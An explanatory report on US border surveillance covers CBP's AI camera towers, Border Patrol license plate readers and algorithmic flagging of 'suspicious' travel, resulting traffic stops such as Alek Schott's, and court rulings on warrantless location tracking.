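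CBP expanded its group of suppliers in September 2023, when it gave GDIT, Elbit's American subsidiary and Advanced Technology Systems Company a shared contract worth up to $1.8 billion over 14 years. Elbit began installing autonomous long-range towers around Del Rio, Texas, in July 2025, according to ASDNews' *Elbit America Brings Proven Counter-Intrusion Systems to U.S. Southern Border* (2025). GDIT has 203 towers covering 566 miles of the northern and southern borders, about one for every 2.8 miles.

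### How many towers there are

Published counts differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 585 | Towers mapped along the Mexican border by January 2026 | EFF |
| 803 | Towers in the field on all US borders | GAO |
| 830 | The same towers, on the next page of the same assessment | GAO |
| 890 | The network that the fiscal 2027 budget proposal would support | FedScoop |
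| 2,300 | CBP's target for March 2034 | GAO |

The figure of 830 looks like a typo for 803. CBP officials told GAO that they would add 1,497 towers to the existing ones, and 803 + 1,497 is exactly 2,300. EFF and other critics have repeated the 830 figure.

The budget's 890 towers include 95 that CBP expects to build during the year, which implies that about 795 are already standing, close to GAO's count. To get from 890 to the final total of 2,300, CBP would have to add 1,410 towers in the six and a half years after fiscal 2027 ends, or about 217 a year, more than twice the 95 in the budget proposal. FedScoop describes all 890 as autonomous, but that probably includes older cameras due for an upgrade. DHS planned to install AI in 148 existing towers in 2026.

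CBP officials said that the 1,497 new towers would go to "coastal and maritime domains," partly in response to a presidential order on border security. The towers' location may matter more than their number, because coasts tend to have far more residents than the Arizona desert.

### A program without a baseline

DHS approves a baseline for each of its largest purchases, which sets the cost, schedule and performance that the program must meet. GAO found that the tower program still had no baseline as of September 30, 2025, more than three years after DHS created the program. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funds and instructions to buy particular towers, and they expected approval by January 2026. They also proposed dropping the affordability analysis to simplify approval. During this time, the program's planned size grew from a provisional 350 towers to 2,300.

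According to GAO, DHS policy did not yet require a baseline at the program's stage, so CBP broke no rule. That policy is lenient for a program with 803 towers in operation. A baseline would commit CBP to a number of towers and to results that auditors could check, though it would not directly protect privacy. The program's current requirements cover detection, availability and data transmission, but not whether an alert leads to an arrest or a rescue. The older towers met all three requirements, and testing had not begun for future deployments.

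Outside scrutiny also weakened. In October 2025 DHS decided to dissolve the office that oversaw major purchases across the department. Officials had restored at least one part of it by May 2026.

### Do the towers work?

CBP mainly argues that the towers save labor. The agency told the San Diego Union-Tribune, whose article Government Technology republished, that automated surveillance frees agents for "enforcement, interdiction and humanitarian missions." GDIT's software also has a label for a person with a long rifle, which could warn agents of danger before they approach. Migrants' Rights Network's *The UK's AI Borders*, which is critical of the towers, reports that they alerted agents to 171 people crossing into Texas in one month of 2022. This count does not show how many people the towers missed, or how many of those 171 people would have been caught without them.

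The best attempt to answer the second question is a study that DHS paid for. Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, used monthly apprehensions in zones along the Mexican border. They compared the change in zones that received new equipment with the change in zones that did not:

effect = (after − before, with towers) − (after − before, without towers)

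Suppose apprehensions fall from 100 to 80 a month in a zone with a new tower and rise from 100 to 120 in similar zones without one. The estimated effect is −20 − 20 = −40, twice the drop a before-and-after comparison would show. As a check, the researchers also built a "synthetic" comparison zone for each deployment by weighting untreated zones so that their combined earlier record matched that of the treated zones.

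Both methods showed that apprehensions fell where Elbit's fixed towers went up. Treyger and colleagues call this strong evidence that migrants avoided the towers. Results for the other equipment were less clear but mostly suggested that apprehensions rose, and the clearest sign of an increase was around tethered surveillance balloons. The journal version, *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Robbins, Treyger and Chang, 2025), reached the same main conclusion.

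Apprehensions depend on both the number of people crossing and the share that agents catch, so the drop does not prove that the fixed towers failed, although some critics read it that way. If 1,000 people cross and agents catch 40%, they make 400 apprehensions. If a tower deters half of those people and agents catch 60% of the rest, they make 300, even though the border is harder to cross. HSToday made a similar point in defense of the towers, arguing that smugglers move elsewhere once enforcement works. Treyger and colleagues acknowledge an explanation less favorable to the towers, that the Border Patrol may have moved agents away from the areas with towers.

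The study covered 27 zones with fixed towers, which were installed in only five rounds, and its data end in 2019. CBP made autonomous towers a formal program the following year, so the study measured older equipment. It also didn't show whether people who avoid a tower give up or take another route. Washington Technology cites a 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* that found that crossers who went around surveilled zones lost twice as much water. Towers that deter people from crossing in one place may therefore make crossing more dangerous elsewhere.

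CBP's own records are a poor substitute for such studies. Agents log which technologies contributed to an apprehension, but GAO found in an earlier review that agents had credited some apprehensions to the wrong equipment.

In 2024 more than 30% of the Border Patrol's camera towers did not work, according to internal memos cited by Government Technology. An official blamed outdated equipment and overdue repairs, while GDIT said its contract had not covered maintenance. CBP told GAO that availability had improved since February 2025 because of spare parts and new radars and cameras. In 2024 CBP expected the program's operating funds to fall 23% short that fiscal year, according to a GAO assessment cited by Reason. By 2025, officials said that deployments had full funding through fiscal 2028 but that maintaining the towers would cost more than CBP had planned.

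GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that CBP had installed more surveillance technology on the Canadian border between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, while the staffing rate for the specialists who monitor it fell. Autonomous towers could ease that shortage, but they would not increase the number of agents available to respond to alerts in person.

The most serious recent evidence concerns whether the towers help rescue people. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) describes the death of José Morales Bernal, who walked into southern New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three new Anduril towers. Landfill employees saw him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. A news digest, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), reports that the two reporters compared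 nearly 4,000 sites of human remains with the positions of almost 600 towers. They found that more than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range since 2015, over 110 of them near Anduril towers.

*Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports 138 sets of remains found within range of towers on Otay Mountain, near San Diego, over four years. The advertised range does not account for hills, but reporters estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the sites. Anduril responded that a death near a tower does not mean that the tower missed anyone. Current and former agents and officials also described algorithms that mistook groups of people for cattle, and alerts that nobody had time to answer. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many people walked past the same towers and survived.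 CBP could investigate each death to find out what the nearest tower recorded, but it does not formally do so.

Published tests fill few of these gaps. Scott said that outside validators and agents take part in CBP's autonomy test. GAO's assessment of the program does not include the false alarm rate or the share of people missed, the two numbers that would matter most.

### Towers that overlook towns

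The towers' cameras can turn in every direction, so agents can point them at towns without new equipment. A New York Times investigation found that over a million people, some of them in Mexico, live where the AI towers could see them, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s surveillance towers can see into neighborhoods* (2026). The investigation didn't establish how many of them agents have watched. The cameras could see playgrounds, people leaving home, and through a bedroom window. The Intercept (2025) reported that CBP, in a 2025 presentation to vendors, asked for "advanced AI" to monitor urban residential areas.

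CBP wanted to put an Anduril tower in San Clemente, a California city of about 62,000 people, to look for boats carrying migrants. The site it chose was 1.5 miles inland, with neighborhoods between the tower and the beach, and the camera might see up to nine miles. City officials proposed a lease that would prohibit surveillance of neighborhoods. CBP offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning them but refused to accept a ban in the contract, because smugglers might land and continue through residential streets, in which case the tower might keep tracking them.

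This reason is sensible, and CBP has a practical motive to mask residential areas, since alerts for every pedestrian would overwhelm its operators. But the agency can change a software setting without asking the city, whereas a lease term would bind the agency. LAist's *San Clemente approves controversial Border Patrol agreement to deploy coastal surveillance cameras* reported that the city's council approved an agreement for the cameras.

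Residents of Calexico, on the Mexican border, also contested a tower next to a public park. Opponents of its lease renewal in 2024 wrote that nobody had applied enough "scrutiny and skepticism" to CBP's proposal, according to inewsource (2024). EFF, which joined the campaign, objected that the proposal included very little about what data CBP would collect or how long it would keep them. The opponents narrowly lost after a recall election removed two officials who were critical of the lease. Local governments have some leverage because CBP often needs to lease their land, but that leverage depends on local politics and doesn't extend to towers on federal property.

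The other main safeguard is a limit on how long CBP keeps images. CBP's internal privacy analysis indicates that the agency may keep them for 30 days, but also provides that "learning training data," the images used to improve the software, should not be deleted. EFF calls this a contradiction. The two rules could apply to separate sets of images, but then the 30-day limit would not cover any picture that CBP copies into the training set. In 2020 CBP said it would work out a deletion schedule for training data with the National Archives. EFF asked the Archives for records of those discussions, and the Archives replied that it had none.

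### What a resident can find out

Rosenthal (2026), in *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, describes an open house at the Border Patrol station in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles from the Rio Grande. An agent demonstrated a new camera by panning across the neighborhood, including Rosenthal's house. The lens was sharp enough to show each pad of a backyard cactus. The agent said the Border Patrol did not generally look into homes, and a colleague added that it used the camera mainly in remote areas, but Rosenthal had no way to check either statement.

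The artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales photographed surveillance towers in Texas and California and asked US Customs and Border Protection for every image it had of him. He filed his requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for federal records. In one request, he gave a tower's exact coordinates and a three-hour period on June 26, 2024, when he had been nearby. High Country News presents his work as a record of the limits of transparency.

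Reporters in southern Arizona were walking on public land to look at a fixed tower when its camera turned toward them, according to The Border Chronicle's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. CBP denied their request for the footage.

Such requests are difficult because CBP stores tower images by event, each with an identifier, so a resident has to know where and when a camera might have recorded them. If CBP does delete images after 30 days, the images could also be gone before it replies. A resident may therefore learn that a tower exists and what it can see, but not whether anyone used it to watch them.

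### The same towers for armed forces

Anduril sold its towers to the military while CBP was still testing them. A 2019 report on TechYes described a Marine Corps contract for the company's sentry towers and for Lattice, the software that combines their sensor data and can detect human figures. Anduril would install and maintain the equipment and train government staff to use it. The company's towers also stand on the southeast coast of England. Elbit, by contrast, built barrier systems in Gaza and the West Bank before it won its contract in Arizona.

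Selling the same product to border agencies and militaries isn't necessarily misuse, since a military base has a good reason to detect intruders. But it does make CBP's training data matter more, because images of border residents could help improve a product that armed forces also buy. Use of Lattice at the border is also growing. CBP officials told GAO that some of their towers already use it to combine data from separate systems, and they were optimistic that it could serve as a stopgap until DHS decides on a common display for Border Patrol command centers.

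## License plate readers and the search for suspicious journeys

License plate readers are cameras that turn passing license plates into searchable records of place and time. A tower can't track a vehicle that drives out of range, but a plate number identifies the same car at the next camera, even hundreds of miles away. Matching sightings to a target was hard for the Georgia Tech models, but with plate numbers it only requires comparing two short strings of text.

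In 2017, CBP got approval for its plate readers as a border tool. The Associated Press (AP) report *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed that the Border Patrol was using such cameras to monitor millions of drivers nationwide, and that local police were stopping people whose journeys looked odd. It draws on eight anonymous former officials and thousands of pages of court and government records.

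### From a photograph to a traffic stop

The Border Patrol hides many of its license plate readers in roadwork barrels and drums, or labels them as jobsite equipment. The cameras photograph plates, and software converts each picture to text and adds the location. A former CBP official said that some cameras also capture the driver's face.

CBP told Congress in its fiscal 2024 budget request that its software, the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System, compares plates with "hot lists" and helps identify travel patterns that suggest illegal border activity. A hot list contains plates that officers already want to find, such as those of stolen cars, so the software could check each passing car and immediately discard any plate that doesn't match. But to find suspicious patterns, an agency has to keep records of everyone's journeys, because it doesn't know in advance whose will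 turn out to be unusual.

The Border Patrol worked on the second method with other agencies in Southern California about a decade ago. Agents used plate records to work out vehicles' usual movements, then looked for "abnormal" routes, including ones that seemed to avoid official checkpoints. A driver can look suspicious for taking back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region.

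Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, so it is unclear how much of the analysis is machine learning. The algorithm could be as simple as a few lines of code that flag every car that passes an inland camera heading south and passes it again heading north within 36 hours. CBP was about to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance systems, including this one, and planned to add more AI to them.

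When the software flags a vehicle, an agent inspects the record. The Border Patrol may then pass a tip to local police, who look for a traffic violation. Speeding, a missed turn signal, the wrong window tint or a dangling air freshener is enough to justify a stop. Officers call these "whisper," "intel" or "wall" stops because they keep the federal tip separate from the official reason. The Supreme Court allows police to stop a driver for one offense to investigate another, as long as the first offense is real, according to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, a summary of a case against such a stop by the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm.

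Former officials said the Border Patrol tried to keep the program out of court documents and police reports, and proposed dropping charges when a case might reveal its hidden cameras. A Texas deputy, Joel Babb, testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports when another agency has sent him a tip. A defense lawyer can't tell from that phrase that there is an algorithm to challenge.

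Another former official described the program as a more advanced version of what agents had always done, which was to develop hunches about smugglers' routes and then find a legal reason to pull someone over. That fairly describes the stop itself, but an agent with a hunch could watch only the cars that passed and had no record of where they had been the month before.

### How the network moved inland

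In a privacy assessment, which explains how a federal agency will handle personal data, CBP (2017) described the purpose of its surveillance systems as "comprehensive situational awareness along the United States border." It wrote that it might hide readers for a set period while it investigated an area or a smuggling route, and would remove them once the investigation or the smuggling ended. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited more than two dozen sites in Arizona for which the Border Patrol had sought permits, and most of the hidden equipment was still there. CBP could reply that smuggling on those routes has not stopped, but if removal depends on smuggling ending, the promise has little force, because smuggling on a major route may never stop.

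In July 2020, CBP updated the assessment to let its officers use plate records sold by private companies (CBP, 2020). These commercial databases included records from parking garages, toll cameras, police departments and the repossession companies that banks hire. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns against federal power, CBP had previously searched only what its own readers collected. The update's stated purpose was still awareness along the border, but the group quotes a passage in which CBP says it wants a broader ability to search plates "nationwide."

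Border Patrol agents can also use the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) national network of license plate readers, which is covered by the DEA's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National License Plate Reader Program* (2024). CBP or the Border Patrol has had access to data from at least three private vendors, Rekor, Vigilant Solutions and Flock Safety. Through Flock alone, the Border Patrol could for a time use at least 1,600 readers in 22 states. In documents that AP obtained, a Border Patrol official boasted that he or she could see that a vehicle had been to Dallas, Little Rock and Atlanta before it arrived south of San Antonio.

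Federal grants added more cameras. Operation Stonegarden, which has existed in some form for nearly two decades, pays for local police to buy plate readers, drones and other equipment, and to work overtime on Border Patrol priorities. It gave out $342 million over four fiscal years, and Congress allocated $450 million for the next four. The Border Patrol connects the readers that local agencies buy with this money to its own computers. In 2021 the sheriff of Ward County, Texas, asked DHS to fund a "covert, mobile" reader that would send data to a Border Patrol intelligence unit.

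Local sheriffs can have good reasons to take part. Cochise County, on the Arizona border, is on a smuggling route, and its sheriff, Mark Dannels, told AP that sharing authority with the Border Patrol lets the two agencies impose consequences and deter people from crossing. This arrangement is harder to justify far from the border, where most of the cars that license plate readers record have nothing to do with it.

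AP found that the Border Patrol had placed at least four cameras in greater Phoenix over the years, several in metropolitan Detroit, and one near the line between Michigan and Indiana that captures traffic toward Chicago. One of the Phoenix cameras was more than 120 miles from Mexico, just outside the border zone, which reaches about 115 ordinary miles inland. Detroit is well inside the zone, since Canada is across the river. Requiring the Border Patrol to keep its cameras within the zone would therefore change little, because it could still record the daily traffic of several of the largest American cities.

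### Two stops in Texas

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck from South Carolina to Brownsville, on the Mexican border, with packages that immigrant families were sending to relatives. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled him over for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop because it thought the truck might carry contraband.

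The officer questioned Gutierrez Lugo about a route that plate readers had recorded. Gutierrez Lugo consented to a search. The officer and the Border Patrol agents who joined in found no contraband, but they found thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers who usually pay that way. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organized crime. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped an attempt to seize the money, the pickup and the trailer. The employer estimated that he had spent $20,000 on legal fees.

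Alek Schott's stop, three years earlier, led to a lawsuit and a jury trial. Schott, who sells equipment to pipeline companies, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs on March 15, 2022, and stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border. In the morning he met a colleague there and drove with her to a customer's site. Federal agents knew all this before he got home. Plate records alone would hardly show whom he met at the hotel, and Babb testified that the agents also used other surveillance technologies.

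Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy, received the tip through a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway. He knew the sender only as "Kiki" and believed that Kiki worked at a federal intelligence center in Laredo, according to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026).

The *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), which Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice filed the next year, reconstructs the stop from body cameras and Schott's dashcam. Babb pulled him over south of San Antonio for allegedly drifting over the line at the edge of the road, but the dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane. Babb said at once that he would only write a warning, then had Schott sit in the patrol car and questioned him for about ten minutes. Babb explained that he didn't write tickets and was looking for drug and human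 smugglers.

Schott refused to let Babb search the truck, so Babb called for a drug dog, which took about 20 minutes to arrive. Body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward just before the dog jumped at the door and barked. The handler reported this as an alert. Three deputies then searched the truck for about 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb then gave Schott a written warning that indicated "No Search."

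Schott complained to the sheriff's internal affairs department, where an officer told him to sue if he did not like how the department worked. His lawyers learned of the surveillance network while investigating the case. Babb had deleted the WhatsApp chat from his phone, but the lawyers recovered some of the messages.

On September 28, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, a federal jury found Bexar County liable. The verdict rested on evidence that Schott had committed no traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). The second finding was necessary because federal civil rights law doesn't make a county liable merely for employing an officer who broke the law. The person suing has to show that the county's own policy or custom caused the harm.

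The jury awarded Schott $76, apparently a dollar for each minute of the stop. The county had already paid him $7,268.46 because the dog scratched his truck, and it may also have to pay his lawyers. *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (Fox, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the verdict an indictment of mass surveillance.

The verdict was narrower than the title of the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) suggests. Jurors decide liability and damages, but only a judge can order a county to end a program. The lawsuit asked for such an order. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) described the county as liable for violating the rights of thousands of people, but Schott was the only plaintiff. A finding of custom implies that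 deputies treated others the same way, but it does not establish how many. It is unclear whether the county has appealed.

The Border Patrol was not a defendant, so the jury did not decide whether its cameras or its algorithm were lawful. The verdict also offers little help to drivers like Gutierrez Lugo. Schott won because Babb invented the traffic violation and a camera happened to be running, but Gutierrez Lugo really was driving five miles an hour too fast. Babb said in a deposition that the state traffic code contains "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for," and an officer who waits for a real violation can legally act on the same tip, at least until the questioning goes on too long.

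### How often the tips are right

CBP has not published a success rate for the program. The available figures come from individuals' recollections and from Texas data on searches of all kinds.

| Success rate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Contraband finds by one former agent in California, after he had learned which patterns looked suspicious | Tau and Burke |
| None known | Interdictions based only on plate patterns, according to a former official in another sector | Tau and Burke |
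| About 10% | Babb's remark that "nine times out of ten" a search turns out like Schott's | Institute for Justice |
| 21% | All searches that Bexar County deputies reported during traffic stops in 2022 (115 of 536) | Institute for Justice |
| Under 50% | All 379,680 searches during traffic stops in Texas in 2022 | Institute for Justice |

The first two claims can both be true. The former agent in California picked the cars himself, and he may have been good at it. The other official was talking about plate patterns without informants or other evidence. Neither gave a number of stops, so 85% could mean 17 out of 20.

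The Texas figures are better documented, but they cover searches made for any reason, not just the tips, and every kind of contraband. Babb told Schott that the dogs would react to the remains of a single marijuana cigarette, so a "find" may have nothing to do with smuggling. The Institute for Justice also alleged that deputies sometimes fail to report searches that turn up nothing. If so, the county's real rate was below 21%.

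The rarity of smugglers suggests that a 10% success rate is more plausible than 85% for the algorithm itself. In the earlier example of a million vehicles that include 100 smugglers, the software catches 90 of them. For 85% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 16 of the other 999,900 vehicles, or one in 63,000. Travel patterns alone seem unlikely to be that accurate. Even a 10% success rate would allow only about 810 false flags, or one in 1,200. If Babb's estimate held for tips from plate data, the tips would be much better than random stops, but nine out of ten of the people searched would still be innocent.

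A travel pattern helps identify smugglers only to the extent that they show it more often than other people do. Suppose that half of all smugglers make a quick overnight trip to the border region, and so does one in 100 other drivers. Among a million drivers, 100 of them smugglers, flagging such trips would pick out 50 smugglers and 9,999 other people, so about one flag in 200 would be right. On a back road where one driver in 100 is a smuggler, the same rule would flag 50 smugglers and 99 others among 10,000 drivers, so about a third of the flags would be right. This is an argument for using the method on known smuggling routes and against extending it to Detroit or Phoenix, where almost everyone on the road has an ordinary reason for the trip.

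Schott's trip was ordinary too. Carrizo Springs is in oil country, where over 100 drilling rigs were operating, and he expected to visit customers in the region about once a week, so a rule that flags short trips would flag him repeatedly. An agent who reviews the same travel records that triggered the flag does not provide an independent check like the one that removed most false alarms in the earlier example. Schott bore the burden of the first independent check in his case, which was the search of his truck.

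### CBP's defense and the response since 2025

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It says the program is governed by a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework," federal law and the Constitution, so that officers use the technology responsibly and for clearly defined security purposes. The agency declines to give operational details, citing national security. It also says the Border Patrol works mainly within 100 miles of the border but may legally operate anywhere in the United States. CBP argued that Texas authorities should not release records to AP because the public could use them to anticipate weaknesses in a police department and avoid detection, which would endanger officers.

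Some of these arguments are persuasive. Smugglers who knew where the cameras were would drive around them. Anyone may write down a license plate on a public road, and courts have generally upheld plate collection there. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, in a challenge to its more than 170 readers, and residents planned to appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026).

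Police reports don't need to conceal that a tip existed to keep a camera's location secret, since an officer could write that a federal agency had flagged the driver's route without naming any camera. The claim about a strict policy framework is hard to test while CBP withholds the details, and the Arizona cameras cast doubt on it.

Objections in Congress came mainly from Democrats, although the program had existed under presidents of both parties. Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Ed Markey wrote to CBP, calling the program an "invasive surveillance network" and asking for details (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*). Representative Dan Goldman and Senator Mark Warner also raised constitutional concerns.

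The analysis has since grown beyond travel. In September 2026 Military.com reported that Border Patrol teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors had reviewed Americans' financial records for signs of smuggling and shared what they found with state and local police. The practice came to light after the Montana Highway Patrol stopped a driver named Kyle Olson. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers* (2025), a running record of the policy, reports that CBP attributed the work to "intelligence-informed analysis" by its Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team. A month later the American Civil Liberties Union reported that police forces were increasingly using their own AI tools to find suspicious drivers, and that these tools drew on arrest records and data from commercial brokers as well as license plates.

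The strongest restrictions came from two states with Republican governors. On August 28, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before The Texas Tribune published an investigation into a state agency that had spent at least $30 million on a surveillance network. Three days later, Florida's transportation department ordered the removal of all plate readers along state highways within 30 days. Alajaji and Schwartz (2026), in *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs*, an article for EFF, welcomed both orders but pointed out their gaps. Florida's order does not cover city streets, county roads or private parking lots. In Texas, local agencies may still buy cameras with local or private money, or with federal money such as Stonegarden grants.

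Other states could follow Florida, whose transportation department revoked the permits for license plate readers beside state highways. Arizona and Michigan also issue such permits for the Border Patrol's hidden cameras, but officials there told AP that they check only whether an application follows state and federal rules and don't know how the agency uses the readers. A state could ask the agency how it uses them and give each permit an expiration date.

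### Safeguards for plate data

CBP's main safeguard is a set of retention periods. Under the 2020 assessment, its officers may search five years of commercial plate records. They may keep the results of a search for up to 30 days if the results interest CBP or another agency, and must otherwise discard them within 24 hours, according to Techdirt's *CBP Updates Privacy Impact Assessment On License Plate Readers* (2020). These short periods apply only to copies of results, so an officer can run the same search again a week later. A five-year window hardly limits pattern analysis, which needs a few weeks or months of history. Limiting the underlying records to a day or two would prevent most pattern analysis while leaving hot lists intact.

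Another common safeguard is to log who searched for which plate and make officers enter a reason for each search. This can deter personal misuse and help auditors find it. Charles links to a report about a police officer who lost their job for using Flock cameras to help an abuser find a victim. But logging suits searches that begin with a particular plate. When software searches everyone's records for unusual journeys, no officer gives a reason for looking at any one driver, and a log would record only that the program ran.

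Some states, including California and Illinois, also prohibit their police from sharing plate data with federal immigration authorities. Police have sometimes broken these bans. AP analyzed disclosures by police agencies and found that some counties in both states had looked up plates for CBP. A ban on direct access doesn't stop a federal agent from asking a local officer to run a search, though search records can expose this afterward.

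Vendors can also break the bans. KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit* reports that police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had given federal agencies access to the city's data without permission, and that the city ended its contract. El Cerrito and Santa Clara County also canceled or declined to renew theirs. Flock says it doesn't share data with federal authorities. But it told AP that it had paused pilot programs with CBP and another DHS agency "for now," which is hard to reconcile with that denial unless the company means only its current practice.

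The pause dates from August 2025, before AP's investigation. The Institute for Justice's *license plate readers* page lists a press release that the law firm put out that month in response. No police agency now lists the Border Patrol as a recipient of its Flock data. Flock chose to pause and could reverse the decision, which does not affect the Border Patrol's own cameras, the DEA network or the readers bought with Stonegarden money.

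Stored plate records can also be stolen. Hackers once broke into a company that supplied CBP's readers and took thousands of plate photos, some showing drivers and passengers. Techdirt noted that CBP did not update its privacy assessment when this happened. A shorter retention period would reduce the damage from a theft like this, but only if it also applied to the contractor.

None of these rules covers the informal group chat that led to Schott's stop. AP obtained more than 70 pages of Northwest Highway chats from June and July 2025, after Schott's lawsuit had exposed the group. Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies were still sharing tips there about quick trips to the border, along with US citizens' home addresses and social media profiles. One participant had turned on WhatsApp's disappearing messages, which automatically deletes the chat so that auditors can't review it.

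## US courts on location tracking without a warrant

Retention periods and search logs protect drivers only if an agency follows its own rules. Under a warrant requirement, a judge must find probable cause before officers may look at the records. The exclusionary rule also lets courts keep evidence from an unlawful search out of a criminal trial. But officers need a warrant only for a "search," and judges disagree about whether looking up someone's past movements counts as one.

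### Why a long record differs from a single sighting

Two older doctrines favored the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could watch a car on public roads. Under the third-party doctrine, which comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company.

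*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited both doctrines. Police investigating a string of store robberies obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 locations, about 101 a day. Each one placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, but together they put him near several of the robberies. The Court held by five votes to four that obtaining the records was a search.

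The Court reasoned that before digital technology, police could tail a suspect for a while, but following anyone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that they rarely tried. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording all their movements, even though passersby could see each one.

A long record also reveals things that no single sighting does, as an appeals court had pointed out in a case about a GPS tracker on a car. Someone who knows all of a person's trips can work out whether that person goes to church every week, drinks heavily, is having an affair or is getting medical treatment.

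Phone records raised two further concerns. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, where an officer tailing a car could not follow. Phone companies also keep these records on everyone, so police can pick a suspect today and see where that person went months ago.

The Court called its decision narrow. It ruled only on seven days or more of records and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

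### Two hours of phone data in *Chatrie*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered location records covering a shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and video indicated that he had been on a phone beforehand, so the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a place at a certain time. They sent it to Google, whose Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes and could locate a phone to within 20 meters.

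The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. Google first gave the police anonymous records of 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. His phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and had gone toward a residential area immediately afterward.

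Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal too little to matter, but Kagan answered that they can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or attendance at a political rally. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far." If officers can choose any two hours from a record of everything, the short period hardly limits them. She compared such a database to a "virtual panopticon," after a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time.

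The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, since users had to turn on Location History and only about a third of account holders had done so. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on without telling them how often it would record their location or that police might obtain the records. In her view, people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone functions.

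Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result because he thought the police had searched Chatrie's property, since Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let Chatrie edit or delete it. Drivers would have a weaker property claim to license plate records, because police or camera companies create them and drivers cannot change them.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent criticized the Court for ruling on an obsolete technique. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The criticism is fair for geofence warrants to Google, but Kagan's holding also covers the tower records that phone companies keep.

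The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled at least its later stages invalid, because the police chose whose data to examine further without returning to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

Chatrie may still lose because courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably relied on a warrant. The trial judge had already applied this good-faith exception against him. The Court also kept the exception for emergencies, so officers can still obtain phone locations without a warrant when they have no time to get one.

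### Three rulings on license plate readers

Cars are a harder case than phones because they stay outside people's homes and a plate reader records them only when they pass a camera. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) relies on this, describing plate reads as separate sightings at fixed points rather than a continuous record of a person's movements.

In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted a similar argument. Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters and generally keeps the records for 21 days. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop the program. The cameras had photographed their cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months, which both found "creepy," according to WHRO (2026).

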